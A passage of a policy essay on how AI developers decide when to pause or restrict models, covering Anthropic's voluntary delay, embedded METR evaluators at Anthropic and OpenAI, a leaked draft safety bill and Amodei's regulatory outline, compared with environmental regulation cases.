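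This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company without a binding promise may still slow down. It may also count against Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, though it is debatable whether six weeks meets that condition.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its results will be ready when the big training run begins, so the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time. If it fixes a serious security weakness before training a model that thieves would want, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

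A voluntary delay also has no rule for when it ends. Anthropic said it would resume releases when its filters were better, without saying how much better. Critics could at least hold OpenAI to the loose wording of its trigger, but Anthropic's delay has no terms to breach, so the company can extend or end it as it likes.

### Giving the declaration to somebody else

Both companies made all of these decisions themselves. But by late 2026, Anthropic had written in version 3.4 of its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

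The most modest step is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) described agreements with METR and three other organizations, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

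Embedded evaluators could have settled some of the questions about Astra, such as which work stopped in August and for how long. But they have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to, who work for an agency with legal powers over the bank. METR can publish a complaint and hope that somebody acts on it. Its access also depends on an agreement with the company, which could make an evaluator reluctant to object in a borderline case. The monitoring contractor in Tangshan that helped a steel mill fake its records shows that a monitor in such a relationship can end up helping the company deceive regulators, although nobody has accused these evaluators of anything similar.

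A draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would have gone only slightly further. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The law would also override some state rules. Anthropic said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

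The court test resembles the "imminent and substantial endangerment" that the EPA had to show in Birmingham in 1971. The EPA had particle readings above 700 and a doctor who could explain them. A government lawyer in an AI case would mostly have the developer's test results, and Anthropic had said in February that such results prove neither that the risk is high nor that it is low. A court that demanded proof of imminent catastrophe would rarely get it. The argument for a strict test is that officials could easily abuse the power to block a product, and a judge offers some protection against an official who has a grudge or favors one company.

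Amodei's November outline is stronger. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his outline would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The fixed wait is attractive because, like Delhi's November restrictions, it leaves less room for hoping that the problem will go away. But somebody would still have to decide which models are "much stronger", and people would dispute that threshold too.

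Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Companies sometimes behave this way, so a law drafted by Anthropic deserves suspicion. However, the outline is aimed at the few companies building the most powerful models, and a power to block their training would hurt them most. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against detailed testing rules than against that power.

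It is also unclear whether the government is ready to make these decisions. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release, but companies still did not know how long a review would take or how much national risk would be acceptable. Some members of Congress wanted a separate "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. An outside authority could also give way to political pressure, as France's ecology minister may have done before the 2015 elections. But a public official who refuses to act can be brought before a court or a legislative committee, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to answer to either over its own thresholds in 2026.
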